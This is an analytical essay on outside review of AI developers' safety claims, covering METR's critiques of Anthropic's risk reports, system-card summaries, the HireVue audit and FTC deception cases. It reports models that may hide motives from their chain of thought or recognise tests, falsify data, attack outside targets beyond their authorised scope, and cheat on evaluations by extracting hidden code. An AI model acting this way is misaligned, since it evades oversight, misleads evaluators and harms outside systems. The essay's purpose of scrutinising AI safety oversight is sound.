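Anthropic uses "sabotage" to mean harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might plant a hidden flaw in code or corrupt the data used to train its successors. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low, but not fully negligible, for the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. Anthropic published two critiques with the report, one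 by its own staff and one by METR, and described METR's as independent.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. A small team read the unredacted report and a draft of the internal critique. The team also saw sample data from Anthropic's earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed one of its danger thresholds. METR had measured the model's abilities before, but not for this review, where its main job was to check the report's argument.

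Anthropic's argument covered nine routes to catastrophe and relied on three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. METR rated the evidence and the reasoning for each claim separately, then stated whether it agreed. It agreed with the first claim, "mostly" agreed with the other two, and found no flaw serious enough to overturn the conclusion.

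The main disagreement was about hidden motives. Anthropic argued that a model with hostile aims would have to plan in words, so staff would probably see signs of it in the chain of thought. METR thought the model might not have to. In reinforcement learning, where developers reward a model for good results, a model could learn to leave certain motives out of its written reasoning. It could also learn to recognise a test without writing that it had, which would make Anthropic's tests less reassuring than they looked. METR still considered this unlikely because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

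METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it wanted to rely on and asked the company to confirm each one. The assumptions included that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, and that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform on a test at any point in training. METR could not publish the answers, but it asked Anthropic to let employees read them so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

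METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic called for volunteers on Slack, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time of publication. That employee's account did not differ substantially from the company's, which offers mild reassurance at most.

METR achieved more by asking questions in writing. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure matters because if developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may just stop writing them down. Anthropic may have believed its first answer, but when METR asked for details, it looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

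METR could not check some other answers. For example, it had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing effort had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. A developer trying to deceive METR could probably have succeeded under this procedure.

### Redactions and revisions

Anthropic gave METR its report both with and without the planned redactions and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had redacted, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had fairly balanced commercial secrecy against the public's interest, and whether any redacted passage was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

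The redactions were fairly small and covered technical matters, such as how Anthropic filters its training data. The public version marks each one where it occurs. METR vouched for this, so readers have some assurance that nothing else was removed.

METR considered only two redacted items material to its assessment: the computing estimates and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. It thought Anthropic was right to withhold them. At METR's suggestion, the public report discloses that Anthropic shared this information with METR, so readers can see which parts of METR's agreement depend on evidence that isn't public.

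Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement, and made no changes. METR's informal understanding was that the company would look for leaked secrets and would not approve or reject conclusions.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in the meantime. The fixes improved the public report. They also mean the published list understates how much METR found wrong at first, though METR deserves credit for printing both counts.

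In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, covered the risk that models would automate research and development. METR again agreed that the risk was low but did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion.

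Anthropic was revising its report during both of these reviews, so METR (2026) published one review of the original and another of the revised version, with an appendix on the differences. Without the first review, readers might have assumed that METR had been satisfied with the report from the start.

### The October 2026 review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the models the company had as of 15 July. One part covers misalignment, in which a model has aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic claims there that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing), that undetected severe misalignment is unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from many kinds of misalignment.

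Three METR staff members responded on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

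This is less contradictory than it sounds. Suppose, to simplify, that a catastrophe requires three things: the model has dangerous aims, it is capable enough to carry them out, and the safeguards fail to stop it. The risk is then the product of three probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold:

risk = P(dangerous aims) × P(capable enough) × P(safeguards fail)

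A product of probabilities can never be larger than its smallest factor. A reviewer who is confident that the model isn't capable enough can therefore accept the conclusion that the risk is low, even if they think the developer's case on aims and safeguards is poor.

The invented figures below compare a confident developer with a doubtful reviewer. They agree about the model's capabilities and disagree about everything else.

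| | Dangerous aims | Capable enough | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, weak model | 1% | 0.1% | 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Reviewer, weak model | 20% | 0.1% | 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Developer, strong model | 1% | 50% | 10% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Reviewer, strong model | 20% | 50% | 50% | 1 in 20 |

Both might call the weak model's risk low, even though their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. For the strong model, the same disagreement is between a risk that some people might tolerate and one that hardly anyone would. The table also understates the strong model's risk, because it leaves the other two columns unchanged, and a more capable model may be better at concealing its aims and getting around safeguards.

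Anthropic could fairly answer that METR accepted part of its argument, since limited capability was Anthropic's own first claim, and that the report covered only the models of July 2026. But a reader who sees several layers of defence will expect the conclusion to hold even if one of them is lost. If METR is right, the conclusion depended mostly on the models' limited capability, and developers are working hard to remove that limit. Anthropic itself lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities may change suddenly as models get larger.

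In a separate November assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's agreement about the July models is therefore weak evidence about the models Anthropic was running by the end of the year.

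Short summaries of the October review tend to omit METR's reason for agreeing that the risk is low. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, uses the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". That is fair for a heading, since it includes both the agreement and the criticism, but it leaves out the reason. A summary that said only "METR agrees the risk is low" would be much worse, because a business customer might conclude that outsiders had checked the safeguards and found them sound, which is close to the opposite of what METR thought.

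### Examples the public could not see

Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which includes examples the company withheld from the public. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring for model misbehavior was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In 2025, METR thought publishing the redacted details would do little for transparency or safety. In 2026, however, leaving out the withheld examples made Anthropic's monitoring look better than METR believed it was. An accountant would probably call this omission material, because an insurer relying on Anthropic's monitoring would surely want to know about it.

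There may still have been a good reason to withhold the examples, because a detailed description of gaps in monitoring could help someone exploit them. Outside readers can't judge whether that reason applied or how serious the gaps were. They learn from METR only that they should trust the monitoring less than the public report suggests. That warning is useful, and readers of a similar report that no outsider had examined would not have it.

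Some numbers did become public from another part of the same risk report, which covers how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

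The public wording was true, but "about two" would have given readers a better idea of the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also said, as Scripps News reported, that the public report understated the acceleration.

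METR had far more access, but Brinsa reports that the accompanying assessment of research speed lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR could point out where a redaction mattered, and it conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of rapid AI self-improvement who complained that the assessment "is missing too much". The assessment is quite informative for readers who already trust METR, but much less so for others.

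### Terms, payment and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review and to redact any part of the text, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company and says that none of its conclusions changed. The published review includes the phrase "far from adequate", so Anthropic evidently did not use its veto to suppress embarrassing criticism in this case.

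Anthropic's veto matters even though Anthropic did not use it, because the public sees only the reviews that a company allows and might never learn that a blocked one existed. The companies in METR's four-company pilot earlier in the year had no such veto. Jurkovic and colleagues explain that they began work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

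The November review had different terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also saw much more. According to Brinsa, between 12 August and 29 October it received benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training figures, and it interviewed researchers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself or get a chance to.

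METR published two reviews of the same risk report sixteen days apart. It wrote one from a single document and the other after about eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. Because the access differed so much, a company or journalist who cites "METR's review of the August report" should state which section that review covered.

METR takes no payment for such work and relies on donations, although AI companies give it free access to their models, Scripps News reports. METR said it also took no payment for an incident report it wrote for OpenAI in 2026. That task differs from reviewing a risk report, because a reviewer has to judge how likely something is that may never have happened. An incident investigator tries to establish what happened in a particular case, and can often do so from logs, provided they are complete.

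Completeness is hard to achieve, as Anthropic found when it looked for incidents involving its own models. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts and identified three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff later gathered transcripts to share with METR and noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity.

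The preparation exposed the gap before METR had examined the missing transcripts. The episode also supports advice from METR's 2025 review, which urged Anthropic to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents so that a statement that it had found nothing concerning would carry more weight.

Anthropic gave its most detailed reply after the November assessment. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would worsen the risk that worried METR.

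This is a serious argument for keeping the details from competitors, but a weaker one for letting Anthropic choose what to withhold, since someone bound to secrecy but not answerable to the company could choose instead. McCandlish's statement is about research speed and does not address the October criticism of the case against misalignment.

### What grade would the October review get?

The table compares the October review with the accountants' rules and with the AI Assurance Levels.

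| Item | October 2026 review | Accountants' rules | AI Assurance Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal report only | Too thin even for a review, which normally involves questions to staff | An unredacted safety case suits AAL-2, but the lack of tests and interviews puts it below AAL-1 |
| Criteria | No agreed line between "low" risk and higher risk | Probably unsuitable for any grade | Recommended, but no widely accepted set exists |
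| Scope | One section of a company's report | Acceptable if the report makes this clear | No matching level, since even AAL-1 auditors examine a system |
| Effort | "Relatively lightweight" | No fixed minimum | Probably less than AAL-1 |
| Reviewers | Three METR staff, with a company veto over publication | Doubtful, because independence must be visible as well as real | A small team suits AAL-1, where independence rules are loosest |
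| Conclusion | Probably right, but poorly supported | No matching form | No matching form |

METR's ties to the industry make the independence item even more doubtful. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to stand aside if accountants' conflict-of-interest rules applied.

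The conclusion is the hardest item to classify. An accountant performing a review could not write that nothing had come to their attention, because the withheld examples had. They would have had to investigate further, and might have ended up giving no conclusion. Jurkovic and colleagues, however, had only a document to work from.

METR gave its best guess anyway, which is more useful to most readers than no guess, because METR has tested many frontier models and its opinion about their capabilities is informative. But the guess depends more on METR's expertise than on procedures another team could repeat, and accountants' grades are meant to describe the procedures used.

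The AAL scale has a different problem, which is that it was designed for auditors who collect evidence about a company, while the October reviewers judged how well a company had argued its case. The AAL-1 label is defensible for METR's 2025 review because METR had questioned the company, interviewed an employee and seen some underlying data. The October reviewers did none of this. Their review was still the more critical of the two, so readers who assumed that a higher level meant a tougher reviewer would be wrong about which review was tougher.

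A label for the October review would need separate entries for the conclusion and the argument. It might read, "This is an outside critique of a company document, with no independent testing. The conclusion is probably correct for July 2026, but the evidence is inadequate to rule out misalignment." This is longer than "AAL-1", but a customer who read it would be much less likely to think that METR had approved the safeguards.

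## Company summaries that read like independent audits

Most people who hear about an outside assessment hear about it from the company that was assessed. The company writes the press release or system card, picks the sentence to quote, and decides whether to mention that the assessor saw only part of the product. Critics call it "audit washing" when a company uses an assessor's name to make a product look more thoroughly checked than it was. A 2021 dispute over hiring software showed that this can happen without anyone lying.

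### HireVue's audit by ORCAA

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants. More than 700 companies used it in early 2021, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. In 2019, a HireVue executive said that facial analysis could account for 10% to 30% of an applicant's score. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, had complained about the software to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. The group called HireVue's tools unproven, invasive and prone to bias (EPIC, 2021).

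On 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) announced that it had removed facial analysis from its new assessments and that an outside consultancy, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), had audited its algorithms. Cathy O'Neil, who led ORCAA, is a mathematician known for her book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, which attacks the careless use of algorithms. *Industry leadership*, a blog post published the same day by HireVue's chief data scientist (Zuloaga, 2021), praised the book and mentioned O'Neil's appearance in a Netflix documentary.

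The audit was much narrower than the announcement suggested. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), O'Neil's team examined one use of one product, HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. Applicants answered questions on a webcam and played psychological games. The software scored them in eight areas, such as adaptability, and ranked them. The highest-ranked applicants went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest. ORCAA did not cover HireVue's custom assessments, which predict outcomes such as an applicant's sales figures at a particular employer.

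ORCAA described its method as "an extended conversation". Its staff read HireVue's documents, then asked people with a stake in the software how it could fail and what that would mean for them. They spoke to HireVue's teams, a customer, a fairness researcher, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. ORCAA and HireVue then agreed which concerns were most pressing and drew up a list of tasks for HireVue.

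The audit led to an improvement. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they seemed to contain too little material, and an analysis prompted by the audit showed that this rate differed between ethnic groups. HireVue traced the difference largely to very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. It checked that its training data included enough short answers, began scoring them automatically, and closed the gap.

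Part of the work also had a proper criterion. Under a rule of thumb in US employment guidelines, a hiring test has an adverse impact on a group if the group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio is 0.70 / 0.75 = 0.93, which is above 0.8. Any two auditors with the same data would get the same ratio. ORCAA explained how HireVue applies this rule but printed no ratio for any real assessment.

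### What HireVue did with the report

ORCAA's first finding was that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". In context, "the assessments" meant the ready-made ones for early-career hiring. HireVue's press release changed this to "[HireVue] assessments", which made the quotation broader. Zuloaga's blog post dropped the brackets, so ORCAA appeared to have written "The HireVue assessments".

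ORCAA had warned that the case it audited was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, and that it had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging one. HireVue's press release called it "a representative use case". HireVue also left out ORCAA's statement that the audit was not a comprehensive audit of its algorithms.

In HireVue's defence, its press release did mention, right after the quotation, that the audit concerned early-career hiring. Zuloaga told The Markup for *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that HireVue had been open to any type of audit and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single case. She also said the case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. If so, "representative" may have fairly described HireVue's own opinion. But HireVue put the word in a sentence about what O'Neil and her team had audited, where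 most readers would take it for the auditor's view.

Readers who wanted to check HireVue's summary had to agree not to share the report before downloading it from the company. Alex Engler, who studied AI policy at the Brookings Institution, objected to this in a Fast Company op-ed that Low (2021) reposted as *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*. Engler thought HireVue had misrepresented the audit, but the agreement prevented him from quoting the auditor's caveats, which would have proved it. ORCAA did not offer its own copy, and *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021) directed readers to HireVue for the report.

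Engler objected mainly that the audit had not examined the assessments people were worried about, those that used facial analysis or predicted job performance. He was right about job performance. ORCAA recorded concerns about facial analysis and HireVue's plan to phase it out, but did no testing of its own. Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors algorithms for bias, told The Markup that HireVue had turned a "very thoughtful analysis into marketing collateral" and was undermining the whole field. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, rejected the charge of misrepresentation and told VentureBeat he was proud of the outcome.

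ORCAA deserves some of the blame. It did not analyse HireVue's code or training data, although Zuloaga says HireVue placed no limits on ORCAA's access. It also took HireVue's word for which fixes were complete. For work like this, an accountant could at most have given a review's negative conclusion, which says only that nothing was found to suggest a material problem. ORCAA instead gave HireVue a short, positive sentence that accountants would reserve for a full audit. That sentence was the easiest to quote, and it carried none of the clear and honest caveats found elsewhere in the eight pages.

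### How system cards describe outside testers

Most of the tests in a system card are the developer's own. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation behind it, and classed 68% of the 519 as internal. Outside testing is even rarer for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The developers of 23 out of 30 agents provided no data from third-party tests, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

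Developers describe outside testing in very different ways. The table draws on the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compiled what companies had published or disclosed in a survey.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers named | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Nine organisations | None |
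| Deepest access | Versions from before release | A version without safety training or filters | Inputs and outputs only, with safety filters off |
| Longest test | Not given | Two to three weeks | Three to five weeks |
| Subjects | Misalignment, such as deception | Biological and cyber risks, deception, break-ins and others | Autonomy, cyber risks, weapons and risks to society |
| Who wrote the summary | Anthropic | OpenAI, which had the final say on the system card | Google DeepMind |
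| Testers' own reports | Allowed, after company review and possible redaction | METR published its full report | No named tester whose report a reader could look up |

Unnamed testers add little to a system card's credibility because readers cannot look up their record or ask them whether the summary is fair. Google DeepMind's outside testers handed over their data and analyses, and the company's own experts rated how serious the results were and wrote the reports. xAI, which develops the Grok models, told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the testers either.

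A list of named testers can also mislead readers. OpenAI's nine organisations include Microsoft's AI red team, and Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. The team may well have done good work, but at most eight of the nine testers were independent. OpenAI lets evaluators check its summaries for factual accuracy before release. This should catch wrong numbers, but evaluators can't insist on adding a caveat to a number that is correct.

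By September 2026, OpenAI was disclosing much more. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Apollo Research tested the model for three days and could read its chain of thought for two of them. Apollo put the model in simulated situations where it might deceive people or sabotage work. In one, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for an earlier OpenAI model.

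OpenAI could have reported only this apparently large improvement, but it also published Apollo's reason for doubting the result. At the highest reasoning-effort setting, Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being tested in about half of the samples. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

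The same card includes an unflattering finding from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the rules prohibited internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The institute noted that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, so its behaviour with real targets might differ.

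The overview at the front of the card omits both Apollo's caveat and the institute's finding. In it, OpenAI says that its own tests show Astra is better aligned than its predecessor and better at staying within its authorised scope. This may be true, since OpenAI is only comparing Astra with a predecessor that did badly. But a customer who read only the overview would not learn that a government tester saw Astra leave its authorised scope dozens of times.

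Anthropic's summaries are uneven in a different way. In its summary for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model remained well below its human engineers at automating AI research, and that METR's external testing "was consistent with this conclusion". That phrase could describe a month of intensive testing or a brief look that found no contrary evidence. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that "a partner" had seen the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but it didn't name the partner, and it assigned the "low severity" rating itself. For Claude Opus 5, by contrast, Anthropic named the UK AI Security Institute as the outside tester of the model's hacking skills.

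Outsiders may also have tested something other than what the company released. The UK AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a way around all of GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute could not properly test the final version. If a company summary said that the institute had tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, it would be true, but most readers would wrongly assume that the institute had properly tested the released version.

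### When the tester writes the report

METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, shows how much a one-line summary can hide. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model kept cheating, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. METR got three very different results depending on how it counted these attempts:

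| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. A company could still quote the lowest to reassure a regulator or the highest to impress a customer, and either quotation would be accurate and carry METR's name. Because METR published its own report, a reader can find the other two numbers and learn why the three differ.

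METR also disclosed the terms. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text, and the company could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. By informal agreement, OpenAI checked only for secrets, and METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result. METR still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Probably few companies have included such a warning in their own summaries of outside tests.

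Better summaries will help only a little while outside testers have so little access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI (2026)* points out that most of them have not seen developers' live internal systems, so even an honest summary would leave readers unsure about the company's internal safeguards.

### Do developers act on the findings?

A reader who learns that outsiders tested a model will probably assume that the developer dealt with whatever they found. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, looks for public evidence of this. Harvard's Belfer Center published the paper on 18 November 2026.

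The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. The researchers then applied a stricter test of significant risk, which 179 findings met.

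The researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). A response counted only if it was a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. Governments did little better. The researchers found some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding action in only one case.

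Developers probably fail to act on fewer than 86% of serious findings, perhaps far fewer, because the study counts a response as missing when a company fixes a flaw quietly or announces the fix without crediting whoever found the flaw. Companies sometimes have a good reason to avoid drawing attention to a weakness. But a documented response doesn't prove that a fix works, as the dispute over GPT-5.5's safeguards shows.

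Casper also co-wrote the AAL proposal, so he was hardly neutral about the need for more formal oversight. But regardless of his views, the study supports the point that if a system card mentions outside testing without describing what changed as a result, readers have no good reason to assume that anything did.

### Would an assurance level prevent this?

Companies can borrow an assessor's authority in several ways, and an assurance level helps with some of them much more than with others.

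**Selective quotation** is the hardest problem for an assurance level to prevent. If HireVue had been able to print "AAL-2" beside "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised", the sentence would have misled more people, because the level would have made it look more solid. A short conclusion written by the assessor, including the main caveats, would have helped if HireVue had been required to reproduce it in full or not at all. ORCAA could have written one in three sentences. The assessor must be willing to include the caveats and must keep the right to publish them if the company objects. A columnist in the Financial Express suggests that the public version should also record any material disagreement between the company and the evaluator, and the reasons for any redactions.

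A company can also **widen the scope** of a finding. A level gives partial protection against this, because a reader who knows that AAL-1 covers a single system will be suspicious if a company cites an AAL-1 report as evidence about all its products. The accountants' grades don't give this protection because they do not depend on scope. Either kind of label would need to state which product and version the assessor examined, and when. HireVue's label might have read "ready-made assessments for early-career hiring, April to May 2020", which would have made the word "representative" hard to justify.

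Dates matter because scope also widens as a product changes. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions fail. A public register could show customers which audits have expired. Without one, the press release about an expired audit stays online and still looks valid.

**Dropping the grade** is easy because nothing forces a company to print it. Phrases like "consistent with this conclusion" and "external testing" contain no grade. If the scale is voluntary, only companies with good grades will display them, and a reader who has never heard of the scale won't notice when a grade is missing. The remedy is a mandatory label that covers the bottom of the scale too, like the accountants' "no assurance" notice.

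Even a mandatory label works only if readers understand it, and the accountants' terms are a poor starting point. A layperson could easily take "reasonable assurance", their highest grade, to mean merely adequate. Adding "moderate" from the AAL scale makes the labels more confusing, because it is not obvious whether moderate assurance is more or less than reasonable assurance. A plain description, such as "outsiders asked questions but ran no tests", would be longer but would confuse fewer people. Designers should test a label on buyers and journalists before anyone is required to print it.

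Assurance levels are most useful when a company calls any outside contact an audit. In 2021 companies could hardly avoid doing this, because the word had no fixed meaning for algorithms. ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, told VentureBeat that an algorithm audit was whatever the chosen auditor was offering. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the auditing company Parity, feared that some firms would sell "ethics washing" as auditing and lower standards. A scale with minimum requirements makes this harder. For instance, AAL-1, the lowest level, requires auditors to run their own tests, so ORCAA's conversation with HireVue would not have qualified, however thoughtful it was.

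But somebody has to stop companies from using the label without meeting its requirements. Accountants can lose their licence for misusing the word "audit", whereas any company can currently write "AAL-2" in a system card. Until a body can withhold or withdraw the label, its reliability depends on the good faith of the companies that benefit from it.

The remaining route is to **choose a lenient assessor**, which an assurance level might disguise. Two reports marked AAL-1 look alike even if one assessor probed hard and the other was hoping for repeat business. Companies may prefer the second kind of assessor. Chowdhury told The Markup that she had declined audits when companies insisted on reviewing them before publication, and those companies could presumably hire someone else. O'Neil most often lost work because lawyers did not want their clients to find a problem they couldn't fix, since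 the clients could then no longer plead ignorance.

A company can exploit ordinary variation between assessors even if none of them is especially lenient. Suppose a product is poor enough that a fair assessor would criticise it 80% of the time and miss the problem 20% of the time. The company secretly commissions *k* assessments, which we can treat as independent, and publishes only a favourable one. The chance of getting at least one favourable report is

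1 − 0.8ᵏ

The chance that a poor product gets at least one favorable report is 20% with one assessment, 49% with three, and 67% with five. With five assessments, readers would learn very little from a favorable published report, even if it was competent and sincere and met every requirement of its assurance level, because a poor product would probably get one too.

A register would expose this if companies had to enter each assessment when they commissioned it, before anyone knew the result. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* includes a public list of METR's work that marks which evaluations METR carried out in partnership with a developer. This is useful, but the list covers only published reports, and readers also need to know about assessments that were never published.

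### What deception law can reach

These remedies have little force without a penalty for companies that cheat. In the United States, the FTC can already act against deceptive business practices in almost any industry. Its case against TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, is a good guide to how far this power extends.

TRUSTe began as a non-profit organisation in 1997. Companies that met its privacy requirements could display its seal, and TRUSTe promised to recertify them every year. The FTC's *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the annual review in more than 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013. The companies continued to display the seal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014), the FTC told reporters that "seals and certifications are persuasive to consumers".

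The second charge is more relevant to company summaries. TRUSTe had required its clients to describe it as an independent non-profit in their privacy policies. It became a for-profit company in July 2008 and announced the change, but it kept recertifying clients who had not updated the wording, some of whom still called it a non-profit in 2013. The FTC held TRUSTe responsible for the false statements on its clients' websites because it had supplied the "means and instrumentalities" of the deception. An AI assessor might face the same charge if it gave developers a false sentence to paste into their system cards, or kept endorsing cards that misdescribed its work.

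TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing. In March 2015, the FTC approved a final order that prohibited the company from misrepresenting its certification process, its corporate status or who took part in its programmes (FTC, 2015). The order also required it to keep detailed records of its work on children's privacy for ten years and to pay $200,000. The payment was less than $200 for each review TRUSTe had skipped, which may well be less than the reviews would have cost.

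Regulators can act even more easily against an assessor that checks nothing. The FTC (2011) brought a complaint against the sellers of a "Tested Green" environmental certificate, who had awarded it to all 129 applicants who paid and required only a name, an address and a credit card. Anyone selling an AI certificate on those terms would be just as vulnerable to a complaint.

In both cases the FTC could point to a plain fact, either that the reviews had not taken place or that TRUSTe was not a non-profit. HireVue's announcement would have been a harder case because ORCAA had done the work, the quotation was nearly word for word, and the press release mentioned early-career hiring. Deception law also covers what a statement implies, so a lawyer could argue that HireVue had implied a broader audit than it got. HireVue would have replied that the full report was available to anyone who accepted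 its terms. California's newer ban on misleading safety statements by frontier developers is more specific, but it raises the same difficulty when every sentence in a summary is true.

A fixed label would make such cases easier to bring. If the law required HireVue to state that its auditor had examined one use of one product and had run no tests on the code, a press release without that statement would break a clear rule, and nobody would have to argue about what the release implied. Someone would still have to check that the label was accurate. Consumers could click on TRUSTe's seal to reach a page on its website that confirmed the holder's name and the dates for which the seal was valid, but in more than 1,000 cases TRUSTe had not done the review behind the seal.

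## Legally required audits in New York City and the European Union

Two laws require companies to hire outside auditors for their algorithms every year. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that screens job applicants, the kind of product HireVue sells. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms, including the recommender algorithms that choose which posts or products a user sees. New York specifies the formulas auditors must use but doesn't set a level of assurance. The EU requires the highest level accountants offer, although it lets platforms supply many of the criteria they are audited against.

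### New York City's bias audits

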